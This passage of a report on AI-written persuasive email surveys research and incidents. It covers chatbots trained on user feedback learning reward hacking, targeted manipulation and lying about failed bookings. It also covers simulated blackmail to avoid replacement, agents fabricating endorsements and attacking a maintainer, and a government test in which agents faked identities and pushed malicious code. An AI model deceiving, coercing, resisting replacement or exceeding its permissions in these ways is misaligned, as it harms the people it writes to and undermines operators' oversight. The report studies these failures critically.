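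| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28 per cent rise means about 280 more hearts per million replies. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But the version with the most weight on hearts started ending conversations for no reason. In one example, a user typed gibberish and the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye.

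This happened because people often leave a heart at the end of a good conversation, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The chatbot learned to imitate the end of a good conversation rather than to hold a good conversation. An email writer trained on opens or clicks could make a similar mistake. People open delivery notices because they are waiting for a parcel, so the writer might learn to make an advert look like a delivery notice.

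Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It also tended to give lower scores to replies that rightly refused a request, and they relied on the separate safety score to correct this. They call the repeated goodbyes reward hacking, meaning that the trained model raised its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The goodbyes were silly but harmless, and easy to spot, but training with simulated users has produced much worse behavior.

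### Four simulated settings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a chatbot learns if some users are "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour can get a favourable response from them. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters and had already received safety training. In each round it talked to the simulated users, and the researchers kept the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They then trained it on those conversations with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely. KTO suits this kind of feedback because it doesn't need to compare two replies to the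 same message. The researchers repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

| Setting | How the simulated users behaved | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | They wanted to do something harmful and liked being supported | To encourage violence, theft or drug use, and even advise on it |
| Booking assistance | They disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip |
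| Advice on actions | They were unsure about something harmful, and if they did it they enjoyed it and gave better ratings | To leave out the risks, so that more of them did it |
| Political questions | Their questions revealed their opinions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the chatbot behaved almost entirely properly, apart from some of its advice on actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Because KTO includes no other way to explore new behaviour, this could emerge only if the chatbot occasionally produced a slightly more harmful reply by chance and that reply got a better rating. Williams and colleagues had expected safety training to be more of an obstacle.

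These conversations lasted only one or two turns. The argument that software will change people to meet its target mostly concerned systems that accept a loss now for a gain later. This chatbot did not have to make that trade, because supporting a harmful plan or lying about a booking pleased the user immediately. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further.

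The booking setting is the most relevant to email. Its users had to rate the chatbot before they could discover the lie, and they weren't especially gullible. Similarly, someone who gets an email with the subject line "Your refund is ready" has to click before she can find out that there is no refund. If the software counts only the click, it doesn't record her later annoyance.

### Targeting the gameable few

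Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, because not everyone who talks to a chatbot about their problems wants encouragement to do harm. The chatbot saw a short description of each user, which implied either that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, or that they made their own decisions. Only the gullible or dependent users rewarded harmful support.

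Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them in harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one pair of tests, the two users sent nearly identical messages and differed only in character. The results also held when the descriptions didn't say the gameable users were gullible, so the chatbot could use other clues.

A hypothetical mailing list of 10,000 recipients shows how targeting can increase clicks. A false deadline raises the click rate of 200 recipients from 10 to 30 per cent, but lowers everyone else's from 10 to 5 per cent. Sending everyone honest emails gets 1,000 clicks, while sending everyone false deadlines gets only 550. Sending false deadlines to the 200 and honest emails to the rest gets 1,040. The software therefore gets the most clicks with honest emails until it can tell recipients apart, when deceiving the 200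 gets more. Deceiving only 2 per cent of recipients is also much harder to see in the averages.

Feedback from users is riskier in this respect than feedback from the paid raters who usually help train chatbots. A model normally has no information about which rater will score its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A mailing system has data on who will receive the email and how that person has reacted before. A persuasion profile, or just a list of past clicks, might work as well as the character descriptions did in the simulation, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

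### Tests and remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues then checked whether standard tests would detect the trained chatbots' harmful behaviour. They used two tests of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained only on gameable users. In the therapy setting, the chatbot trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored the same as the original. The test questions came from general collections and presumably lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

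The researchers added more safety training by mixing examples of good behaviour into every round, in some runs as much as three quarters of the data. This did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, but it improved the test scores. That made matters worse in one way, because a company that relied on those scores would have thought the problem solved.

They also tried filtering the training data. Before each round of training, GPT-4o-mini checked the conversations and removed any in which it classed the chatbot's behaviour as harmful. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter didn't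 flag this as harmful, and a traveller might well take it for helpful advice.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised and removed most harmful replies, but the chatbot still became harmful. It seems to have learned the general tendency from borderline conversations that the filter had passed. An email company that screens its training data for false claims could have the same problem with slightly misleading ones.

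Asking a model to explain itself didn't help much either. Williams and colleagues had a chatbot from the therapy setting, trained with users of whom 10 per cent were gameable, write out its reasoning before each reply. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. It was also quite often willing to deceive people, supposedly for their own benefit. They call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding reasons for what one already wants to do. The chatbot's training had not rewarded the reasoning itself.

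The chatbot's written reasoning is weak evidence that it intended to manipulate anyone, because such reasoning may not describe what produced the reply. It is better evidence that operators should not rely on a model's own account of why it wrote something.

### Moloch's Bargain

The researchers in those experiments had set up the simulated users to reward harm. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used audiences with no such instruction. The title is their name for a system that behaves worse as it gets better at competing. They trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for products, speeches for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. They always instructed the models to stay true to the source material.

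For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two texts. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, each of whom chose one. El and Zou's examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. The simplest training method fine-tuned the model on the text most characters preferred. Another method, which generally produced more persuasive texts, also trained the model to predict the characters' comments on both versions.

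GPT-4o checked for bad behaviour in texts about 1,024 new products, 1,024 candidates and 1,024 stories. The table gives the share of texts it flagged before and after the writer's training with the characters' comments.

| What GPT-4o flagged | Qwen: before and after | Relative change | Llama: before and after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | +39.6% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
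| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% → 29.87% | +11.9% | 23.02% → 24.97% | +8.5% |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70% → 7.23% | +26.8% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | +16.3% | 0.98% → 1.37% | +39.8% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |

The relative changes make the effects look larger than they are. Qwen's 188.6 per cent rise means about 32 more flagged posts out of 1,024, and its 39.6 per cent rise in misrepresentation means about four more flagged sales pitches. GPT-4o's inconsistency matters at that scale. When it checked the untrained model's pitches several times, it flagged seven in one run and ten in another.

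The figure for disinformation in posts is the most misleading. El and Zou report an average relative increase of 71.1 per cent across both models and both training methods, but this gives equal weight to Qwen's increase and Llama's decrease, although Llama started with a much higher rate. The average rate rose from 4.7 per cent before training to 5.2 per cent after it, a relative increase of only about 11 per cent.

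"Disinformation" also has an unusual meaning here, because GPT-4o flagged any figure that wasn't in the source, whether or not it was true. In one example, an article said a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post said 80. That is a real error, but most people would not call it disinformation.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Misrepresentation in sales pitches and populist language in speeches increased again for both models and both training methods. The other results were less consistent with the first experiment, as disinformation in posts fell in three of the four combinations and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly on average. The finding about sales pitches, which is the most relevant to email, is therefore one of the more reliable, although the rates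 of misrepresentation are low.

They also checked one result with real people. Thirty-eight participants read pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after, and chose the pitch that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent). That almost matches the gain with simulated customers, so what appeals to simulated customers can appeal to people too. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, but each person made many of them and the study used only 49 pairs of pitches, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value of .00016 suggests.

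The participants judged which pitch they preferred, not whether it was honest. Still, dishonesty seems to have contributed little to the trained model's success. Llama's pitches won about 6 percentage points more often after training, but the share that GPT-4o flagged rose by only 0.3 points. Unless GPT-4o missed a great deal, an operator could discard every flagged pitch and keep nearly all of the gain. El and Zou's results give good reason to check what a trained writer produces, but they don't show that a company has to choose between honesty and sales.

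### How much carries over to real recipients

A weakness of these experiments is that language models played the audience. Williams and colleagues decided in advance that gameable users would reward harmful replies, and they accept that the setting with advice on actions was unrealistic. Their experiments show what a model learns when such users exist, but not how many there are. This matters less because the result required only 2 per cent of users to be gameable, and a large mailing list probably contains some people who respond well to a message that is bad for them.

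Some evidence also comes from real people. In research by Wen and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues, training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and programming questions. The stakes were lower, but the models did this without any information about the raters as individuals. However, real recipients can check a claim, complain or remember a sender who fooled them, and El and Zou acknowledge that this might reduce the problem.

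*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports a modest effect in the same direction as the one Williams and colleagues found. When biased users made up a tenth of the population, a model's deception rate rose from 26.94 to 30.51 after fine-tuning and from 27.93 to 31.10 after KTO.

Another possible objection is that most of the models were small. Williams and colleagues got similar results with several Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, and the Meta chatbot that learned its goodbyes has 70 billion. All of these are much weaker than the best models of 2026. A stronger model might be better at recognising that its operator would not want it to lie, or at working out which recipients would believe a lie. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve, but their experiments can't show whether it will.

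The small size of the models studied is a weaker objection for email than for chatbots, because an operator who needs millions of texts has good reason to use a cheap model. AdLlama was slightly smaller than the models in the simulations, and Nextdoor's reward model was the smallest version of GPT-3.

In deployed systems, training on reactions has brought more clicks, visits and hearts. The chatbot's goodbyes are the clearest published sign of a model exploiting its training target with real users. Lying about bookings, encouraging drug use and singling out gullible people have appeared only in simulations. The studies of Nextdoor's emails and Meta's adverts measured engagement, so they can't rule out milder manipulation, such as routinely choosing the most frightening phrase in a post.

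Unlike the targeting chatbot, those two systems also had no information about the person reading. Nextdoor's software processed each post once and reused the chosen line for about 600 emails on average, and AdLlama worked from the advertiser's text. Neither could have written differently to gullible and sceptical readers. Zeng and colleagues list personalisation as a future improvement, if they can keep computing costs down, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that operators could extend their method to personalised email campaigns.

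## Agents that write to people without being asked, 2025 and 2026

The software at Nextdoor and Meta wrote to audiences that someone else had picked, solely to get a response. An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps with little supervision, using a goal and tools that an operator gives it, such as a web browser or a mailbox. An agent with a mailbox can choose whom to write to and why.

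Suppose the exercise company tells an agent to fill its Tuesday class. The agent could email lapsed members, but it could also ask a local doctor to refer patients, offer a journalist a story or press an instructor to work for free. Each email is meant to persuade someone, but only as a step towards filling the class. The doctor and the journalist never joined a mailing list, so they have nothing to unsubscribe from. The agent may write to each of them only once, so there is no split test or holdout group to measure the email's effect. The agent also needs no training on recipients' reactions, because a large language model can already write a persuasive email.

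### Blackmail in a simulation

The best-known experiment on how far an agent might go is "Agentic Misalignment", which the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic had already described one version of the test in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for its Claude Opus 4. In that version, an engineer who was having an affair planned to replace the model, and in most runs the model threatened to expose the affair if he went ahead. Anthropic then gave other companies' models the same test. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent.

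In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, this is closer to coercion than manipulation, because the threat works only if the engineer understands it. Making the threat also requires only a way to send him a message.

Critics object that the scenario was contrived, and Anthropic partly agrees. It called a harsher version, in which a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, "extremely contrived". The objection is a good reason not to treat 96 per cent as a forecast, because the test presented the model with a damaging secret and its imminent replacement together, and few offices will ever do that. If one agent in 100,000 met such a situation, a blackmail rate of 96 per cent would mean about one case per 100,000 agents. But the experiment did show that these models will threaten someone in some circumstances despite their safety training.

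According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on this test, meaning that none of them blackmails anyone. The company blames the earlier blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on its own survival.

A perfect score is less reassuring if the model was trained on similar problems. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a misbehaviour rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios of this kind, but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Training on examples of giving difficult advice, which were much less like the test, produced the same improvement with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. This is more convincing evidence of a general change,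 but all these figures come from Anthropic and cover only its own models.

In follow-up research, Anthropic looked for other failures in simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human proxy. These examples show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for them.

### Invented endorsements from the AI Village

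Agents have also written to real people, usually with much less at stake. The AI Village is a public experiment in which Sage, an American non-profit, gives several agents their own computers and email accounts, a shared chat and an open-ended goal. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, published in November 2025, describes two weeks in which four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

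One goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. An agent built a web tool that checks whether someone is eligible for benefits, and all four Claude agents then promoted it to charities. Only Heifer International replied, and two of its staff separately turned the tool down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof", another name for Cialdini's principle of consensus. The agents then cited Heifer in dozens of emails to other organisations.

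| Agent | What it claimed about Heifer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer found the tool valuable and had tested how fast it loaded |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Heifer had highlighted its potential for addiction recovery programmes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted it |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Heifer had validated it and was deploying it around the world |

The agents did much the same when their goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game. They invented user numbers and testimonials from teachers. Sonnet 4.5 also claimed to have followed one games channel for years, an appeal to liking.

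The operators discovered all this by comparing the emails with the agents' records. They also searched the agents' written reasoning for a stated intention to lie and found none. When one agent made up user numbers, for example, it wrote only that such figures would demonstrate relevance. Opus 4.1's memory contained both Heifer's refusal and the claim about social proof. The false statements may therefore have been mistakes, but every example in the emails made the product look better. Errors unrelated to the goal would sometimes have made it look worse.

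The other companies' agents sent too few emails for a fair comparison. GPT-5 sent seven, with made-up endorsements like those of the Claude agents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven accurate ones. AI Village noticed that most of the false claims in the game promotion started after about five to ten emails, so Gemini might have started making false claims too if it had sent more.

### Thank-you notes and other unwanted mail

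On Christmas Day 2025, the AI Village's goal was to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 sent thank-you emails to famous programmers, including Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Pike published the email with a furious reply. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) reconstructed what happened from the project's public logs. The agent itself had chosen Pike and found his address, and after writing to him it began looking for a fourth recipient.

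The email openly came from an AI and asked for nothing, so it was barely persuasion. It is relevant here because of how the agent measured success. The agent logged the act of kindness as complete once the count in its sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. An act of kindness that infuriates its recipient has presumably failed, but the agent did not take Pike's reaction into account.

According to the It's FOSS article *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, AI Village later acknowledged that its agents had treated the goal as a reason to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, and that other recipients had complained. The operators then told the agents not to send unsolicited email. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, said they probably should have done so when the agents first wrote to charities. Willison thinks the operators had worried about the wrong thing. He expects agents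 to make mistakes, but objects to letting them email strangers without a person checking first.

Some operators see the emails and let them continue. In February 2026, Jack Parnell, a British software developer, asked an agent called ColonistOne to market his social network for AI agents. Hindustan Times' *Strange new world* reports that between June and September the agent sent 2,150 emails to journalists, AI researchers and academics, asking whether it had discovered something new in their field. Parnell hadn't expected this but did not stop it, because he wanted to let the agent do the task its own way. When one professor complained to Parnell about the emails, the agent wrote to the professor to criticise the complaint.

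It is hard to tell from outside whether the questions were indirect marketing or the agent had drifted from its task. A request for expert help is more flattering than an advert. About 60 people replied, or just under 3 per cent, and some of them were angry or told the agent not to write again. Parnell pays $80 to $100 a month to run the agent, so over four months each email cost him less than 20 cents, even if the agent did nothing else. At that price, an operator has little financial reason to care about the low reply rate.

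Two smaller cases involve false or doubtful urgency. Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent* describes Gaskell, one of seven agents organising a technology networking event under three people's supervision. Gaskell emailed a reporter an "exclusive" that it had also offered to other reporters, a false appeal to scarcity that the reporter discovered by asking. In May 2026 Willison (2026) criticised another trial, in which an agent that had made mistakes in its orders often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". The orders may really have needed changing, but the agent had caused the problem and the suppliers had to spend time fixing it.

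### A public attack on a maintainer

Agents working on open-source software have a stronger reason to pressure a particular person. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to approve it. An agent with a coding task may therefore be unable to finish until the maintainer agrees.

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. Other OpenClaw agents were already causing trouble for no apparent purpose. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes one that an engineer had used to compile a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts.

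Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer who handled MJ Rathbun's proposal, closed it because the project requires a person who understands any new code to be involved, and because he had set this easy task aside for beginners. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then looked up his past work and personal information and published a blog post about him. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice and insecurity, presented invented details as fact and urged the project to judge code on its merits. It posted a link in the discussion of its rejected code, so the attack was easy to discover. The agent later apologised.

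The operator eventually came forward anonymously and said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. The operator claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

The agent also had a file describing its personality in ordinary English. Its instructions were to have strong opinions and not to back down when it was right, but not to be an "asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when the line about not backing down had appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5 per cent chance that a human posed as an AI. These are the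 estimates of one person, who was the target, but he also sets out the evidence against his preferred explanation, in particular that nobody can verify the operator's story.

The post did not get the code accepted, but it did persuade some onlookers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link to the agent's blog rather than reading his account or the full discussion. Commenters are not a random sample, so this share does not measure how persuasive the post was. Still, the public post reached many people who did not know the facts, while a hostile email would have reached only Shambaugh, who did.

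### False identities in a government test

The most serious case so far came from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the conditions differed from those ordinary customers get.

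In one run, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them to run harmful code. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* calls these phishing emails, but AISI describes messages sent through an online file-transfer service.

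AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They ended all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on people being alert.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible within the rules, which may have encouraged agents to look for other ways to solve it. That can't be the full explanation, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

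This agent's behaviour comes much closer to showing intent, in Carroll and colleagues' sense, than a table of success rates does. The agent had other options, observed how people reacted and changed its approach in response. It is unclear whether it foresaw any effect on a real person. According to the technical report, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real, and the agent may at times have taken them for part of the exercise. Even if it made that mistake, the maintainer faced the same pressure.

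How often agents do this is also uncertain. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. One of those runs, which accounted for two of the actions, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine were among 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of about 21 per cent. That rate is a poor guide to how often a fresh agent would start deceiving people on its own, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one agent's sustained effort and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

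## Why recipients and senders do not notice

AISI found out what its agents were doing because its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. A mailing system that starts to manipulate people usually gives no such sign. Each recipient gets an email that looks much like the last one, and the operator sees sales go up.

### What a recipient can see

People know many of the tricks in marketing email. Sergeeva, Rohles and colleagues (2023), in *We Need a Big Revolution in Email Advertising*, collected 7,050 advertising emails and sorted the tactics in their subject lines into nine kinds, several based on Cialdini's principles. They then gave 32 university students and staff a mock inbox of 21 emails and asked them to think aloud as they opened, deleted or reported each one.

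Participants often described the tactics before the researchers listed them. All of them rejected deception, such as a "Re:" that makes an advert look like a reply. Many thought urgency was manipulative, and one no longer believed it "because it's always urgent". Participants were more tolerant of subject lines that aroused curiosity or offered a genuine favour. Several said the tactics would not work on them but might work on other people.

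A recipient has no good way to check that belief. She never sees the email she would otherwise have received, so she can't tell whether she would have bought anyway. She doesn't see other people's emails either, so even if a member of the exercise company spots the pressure in "Only two days left", she can't tell that her neighbour gets plain news about classes. Sergeeva and colleagues' participants had an easier task than most recipients, because they were looking at subject lines in a study about advertising.

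People can miss even strong steering. When Salvi and colleagues told a chatbot to push sponsored books, only 22 per cent of users reported any bias afterwards. About 80 per cent of the books those users named were sponsored, so users mostly struggled to suspect bias in the first place. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, only 15 per cent reported bias, although 41 per cent chose a sponsored book, about twice the share expected by chance. Hiding its intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but an operator worried about complaints might accept the loss of persuasiveness.

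### Writing with a biased assistant

Some experiments have tested writing assistants that suggest the next words as a person types, measuring both how much the software influenced people and whether they noticed. The participants were writers rather than recipients, but popular email programs include such assistants, so a biased one could also influence a marketer drafting an email.

Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others got suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. Afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant was instructed to argue in favour said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote unaided. The critical assistant had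 a similar effect in the other direction. Both shifts were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Only 10 per cent of writers noticed that the assistant's suggestions were one-sided when it shared their opinion, compared with 30 per cent when it took the opposite view. Yet writers were less likely to think the assistant had influenced them when it took the opposite view, and only about 20 per cent of them thought so.

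People's reports of whether the assistant influenced them are weaker evidence than they seem. If it changed about one answer in ten, most people who denied any influence could have been right, and nobody knows what each of them would have thought after writing without it. The finding that people missed the bias is stronger, because independent raters judged that 86 per cent of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side.

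*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports a follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues with 2,582 participants. In the first of two experiments, people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of its suggestions. Another group, who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, shifted less, so new information can't fully explain the effect.

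In the second experiment, people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with an AI assistant again moved towards its side, while the control group's did not. Roughly three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

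The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear beside each biased suggestion to work. Each study covered only one writing session, so they don't show whether the shift lasts or grows with repeated use.

A person can also judge each suggestion sensibly and still get a one-sided view. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people using an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had determined which ideas they saw. Similarly, our member may correctly believe every reason to renew that the exercise company sends her, while the software leaves out the fact that she attended only twice last year.

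### Recognising and labelling AI text

Readers often can't tell whether an AI wrote a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message arguing for one of four policies. Among those told nothing about the author, 31 per cent thought an AI had written it, 39 per cent thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* found no consistent link between people's attitudes to AI and their ability to recognise its writing.

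Sales figures don't necessarily show whether software or a person wrote an email, either. Chicago Booth's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department* describes a field experiment in which the online retailer Wine Access sent one group of customers an email written by Claude and another group an email from its own writers. Both emails increased wine purchases.

Telling readers that an AI wrote a text may not protect them much. Gallegos and colleagues told some participants that a message came from an expert AI model and others that it came from a human policy expert, and nearly all of them believed what they were told. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, and the effect of messages labeled as AI differed from that of unlabeled ones by 0.1 points, give or take about 1.8. These messages relied on evidence, however, and the researchers expect that a label might weaken a text more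 if it tries to sound personal, as many marketing emails do.

A test with a chatbot gave a similar result. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), support for a policy rose by 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 points with one, although 97.8 per cent of those who saw the label remembered it. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them did reduce its effect.

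That result suggests that an email should disclose its purpose rather than its author, but other warnings have been less successful. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 participants, some of whom saw a label describing the AI as sycophantic. They trusted it slightly less than people who saw no label, but the label had limited effect on how far they followed its advice. Salvi and colleagues warned some shoppers about the sponsored books and labelled each one, and the share choosing them fell from 61 to 56 per cent. The difference was not significant, but the warning may have helped somewhat, since the standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1.

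Some research does find that AI labels put people off. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when told that an AI had written them. Such judgements are a poor guide to what changes minds, but clicks provide stronger evidence. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports a field test in which disclosing the use of AI in visual adverts reduced the click rate by about 31.5 per cent.

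These findings can be consistent if a label mainly affects whether people pay attention. Participants in a paid experiment read the message whatever its label, while someone scrolling past an advert can ignore it. An AI label in an email's subject line might therefore lead fewer people to open the email without protecting those who do.

Labels can also make unlabelled messages seem more trustworthy. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier research in which warnings on some items made those without warnings more credible. If only scrupulous companies labelled their AI-written emails, recipients might trust other companies' emails more.

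### Why a click doesn't show what caused it

The operator has far more information than any recipient, but most of it concerns the target metric. The system's dashboard shows marketers charts of clicks and purchases, which rise whether the software has found a better way to serve people or a better way to frighten them. Deceptive Design's *AI, hypernudging and system-level deceptive patterns* describes advertisers who load several adverts into an automatic testing tool and come back weeks later to find that it has kept the one with the most clicks. That process does not examine why people clicked.

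Williams and colleagues examined the version of their chatbot with the highest user ratings, because a company would choose that version. In their simulations, it had also learned to lie about bookings or encourage drug use.

Suppose two members of the exercise company each ignore a plain reminder, then renew after a deadline email. One had wanted to renew but kept forgetting, so the deadline helped her. The other renewed in a panic and will not attend a single class. Their records are identical, so the updating formula gives both the same estimate for deadline emails, and the software sends both members more of them.

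More data of the same kind won't show whether the deadlines help either woman. After a hundred emails, the software will have a precise estimate only of how often each woman responds to them. To find out whether they help her, the operator would need different information, such as whether she goes to the classes or what she says when asked a few months later. Purchases are better evidence than clicks because they cost the buyer money, but both women in the example made a purchase, so purchases don't distinguish them either.

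Williams and colleagues list several reasons why people reward behaviour that harms them. The harm may come later, they may not see what the software did, or they may like having their opinions confirmed. Software can exploit a weakness without identifying it. Deceptive Design describes a hypothetical system that detects a person's dyslexia and uses confusing wording to get her to sign a contract. A simpler system could do the same after learning only that she signs more often when the sentences are long.

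### How many people a test needs

An operator who suspects a problem might run a split test, sending half the recipients the software's emails and the other half plain emails. Whether the test finds anything depends on how many people the manipulation affects.

Suppose manipulation raises the purchase rate from 5 to 10 per cent among 2 per cent of recipients and does nothing to the other 98 per cent. The average across the list is then

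0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 10% = 5.1%.

The operator therefore has to detect a difference between 5.0 and 5.1 per cent. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (the significance level) and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (the power). If the purchase rates in the two groups are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is about

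n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The terms in square brackets measure how much purchases vary by chance. The difference in the denominator is squared, so detecting a difference one-tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many people. Here the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0484) / 0.001², or about 750,000 people in each group.

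If the operator knew in advance which people were affected, it could test them alone. It would then be comparing rates of 5 and 10 per cent, and about 430 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The table shows what happens when the operator tests a segment of the list that contains some of these people.

| Share of the tested people who are affected | Purchase rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
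|---|---|---|
| 2% (the whole list) | 5.0% and 5.1% | 750,000 |
| 10% | 5.0% and 5.5% | 31,000 |
| 50% | 5.0% and 7.5% | 1,500 |
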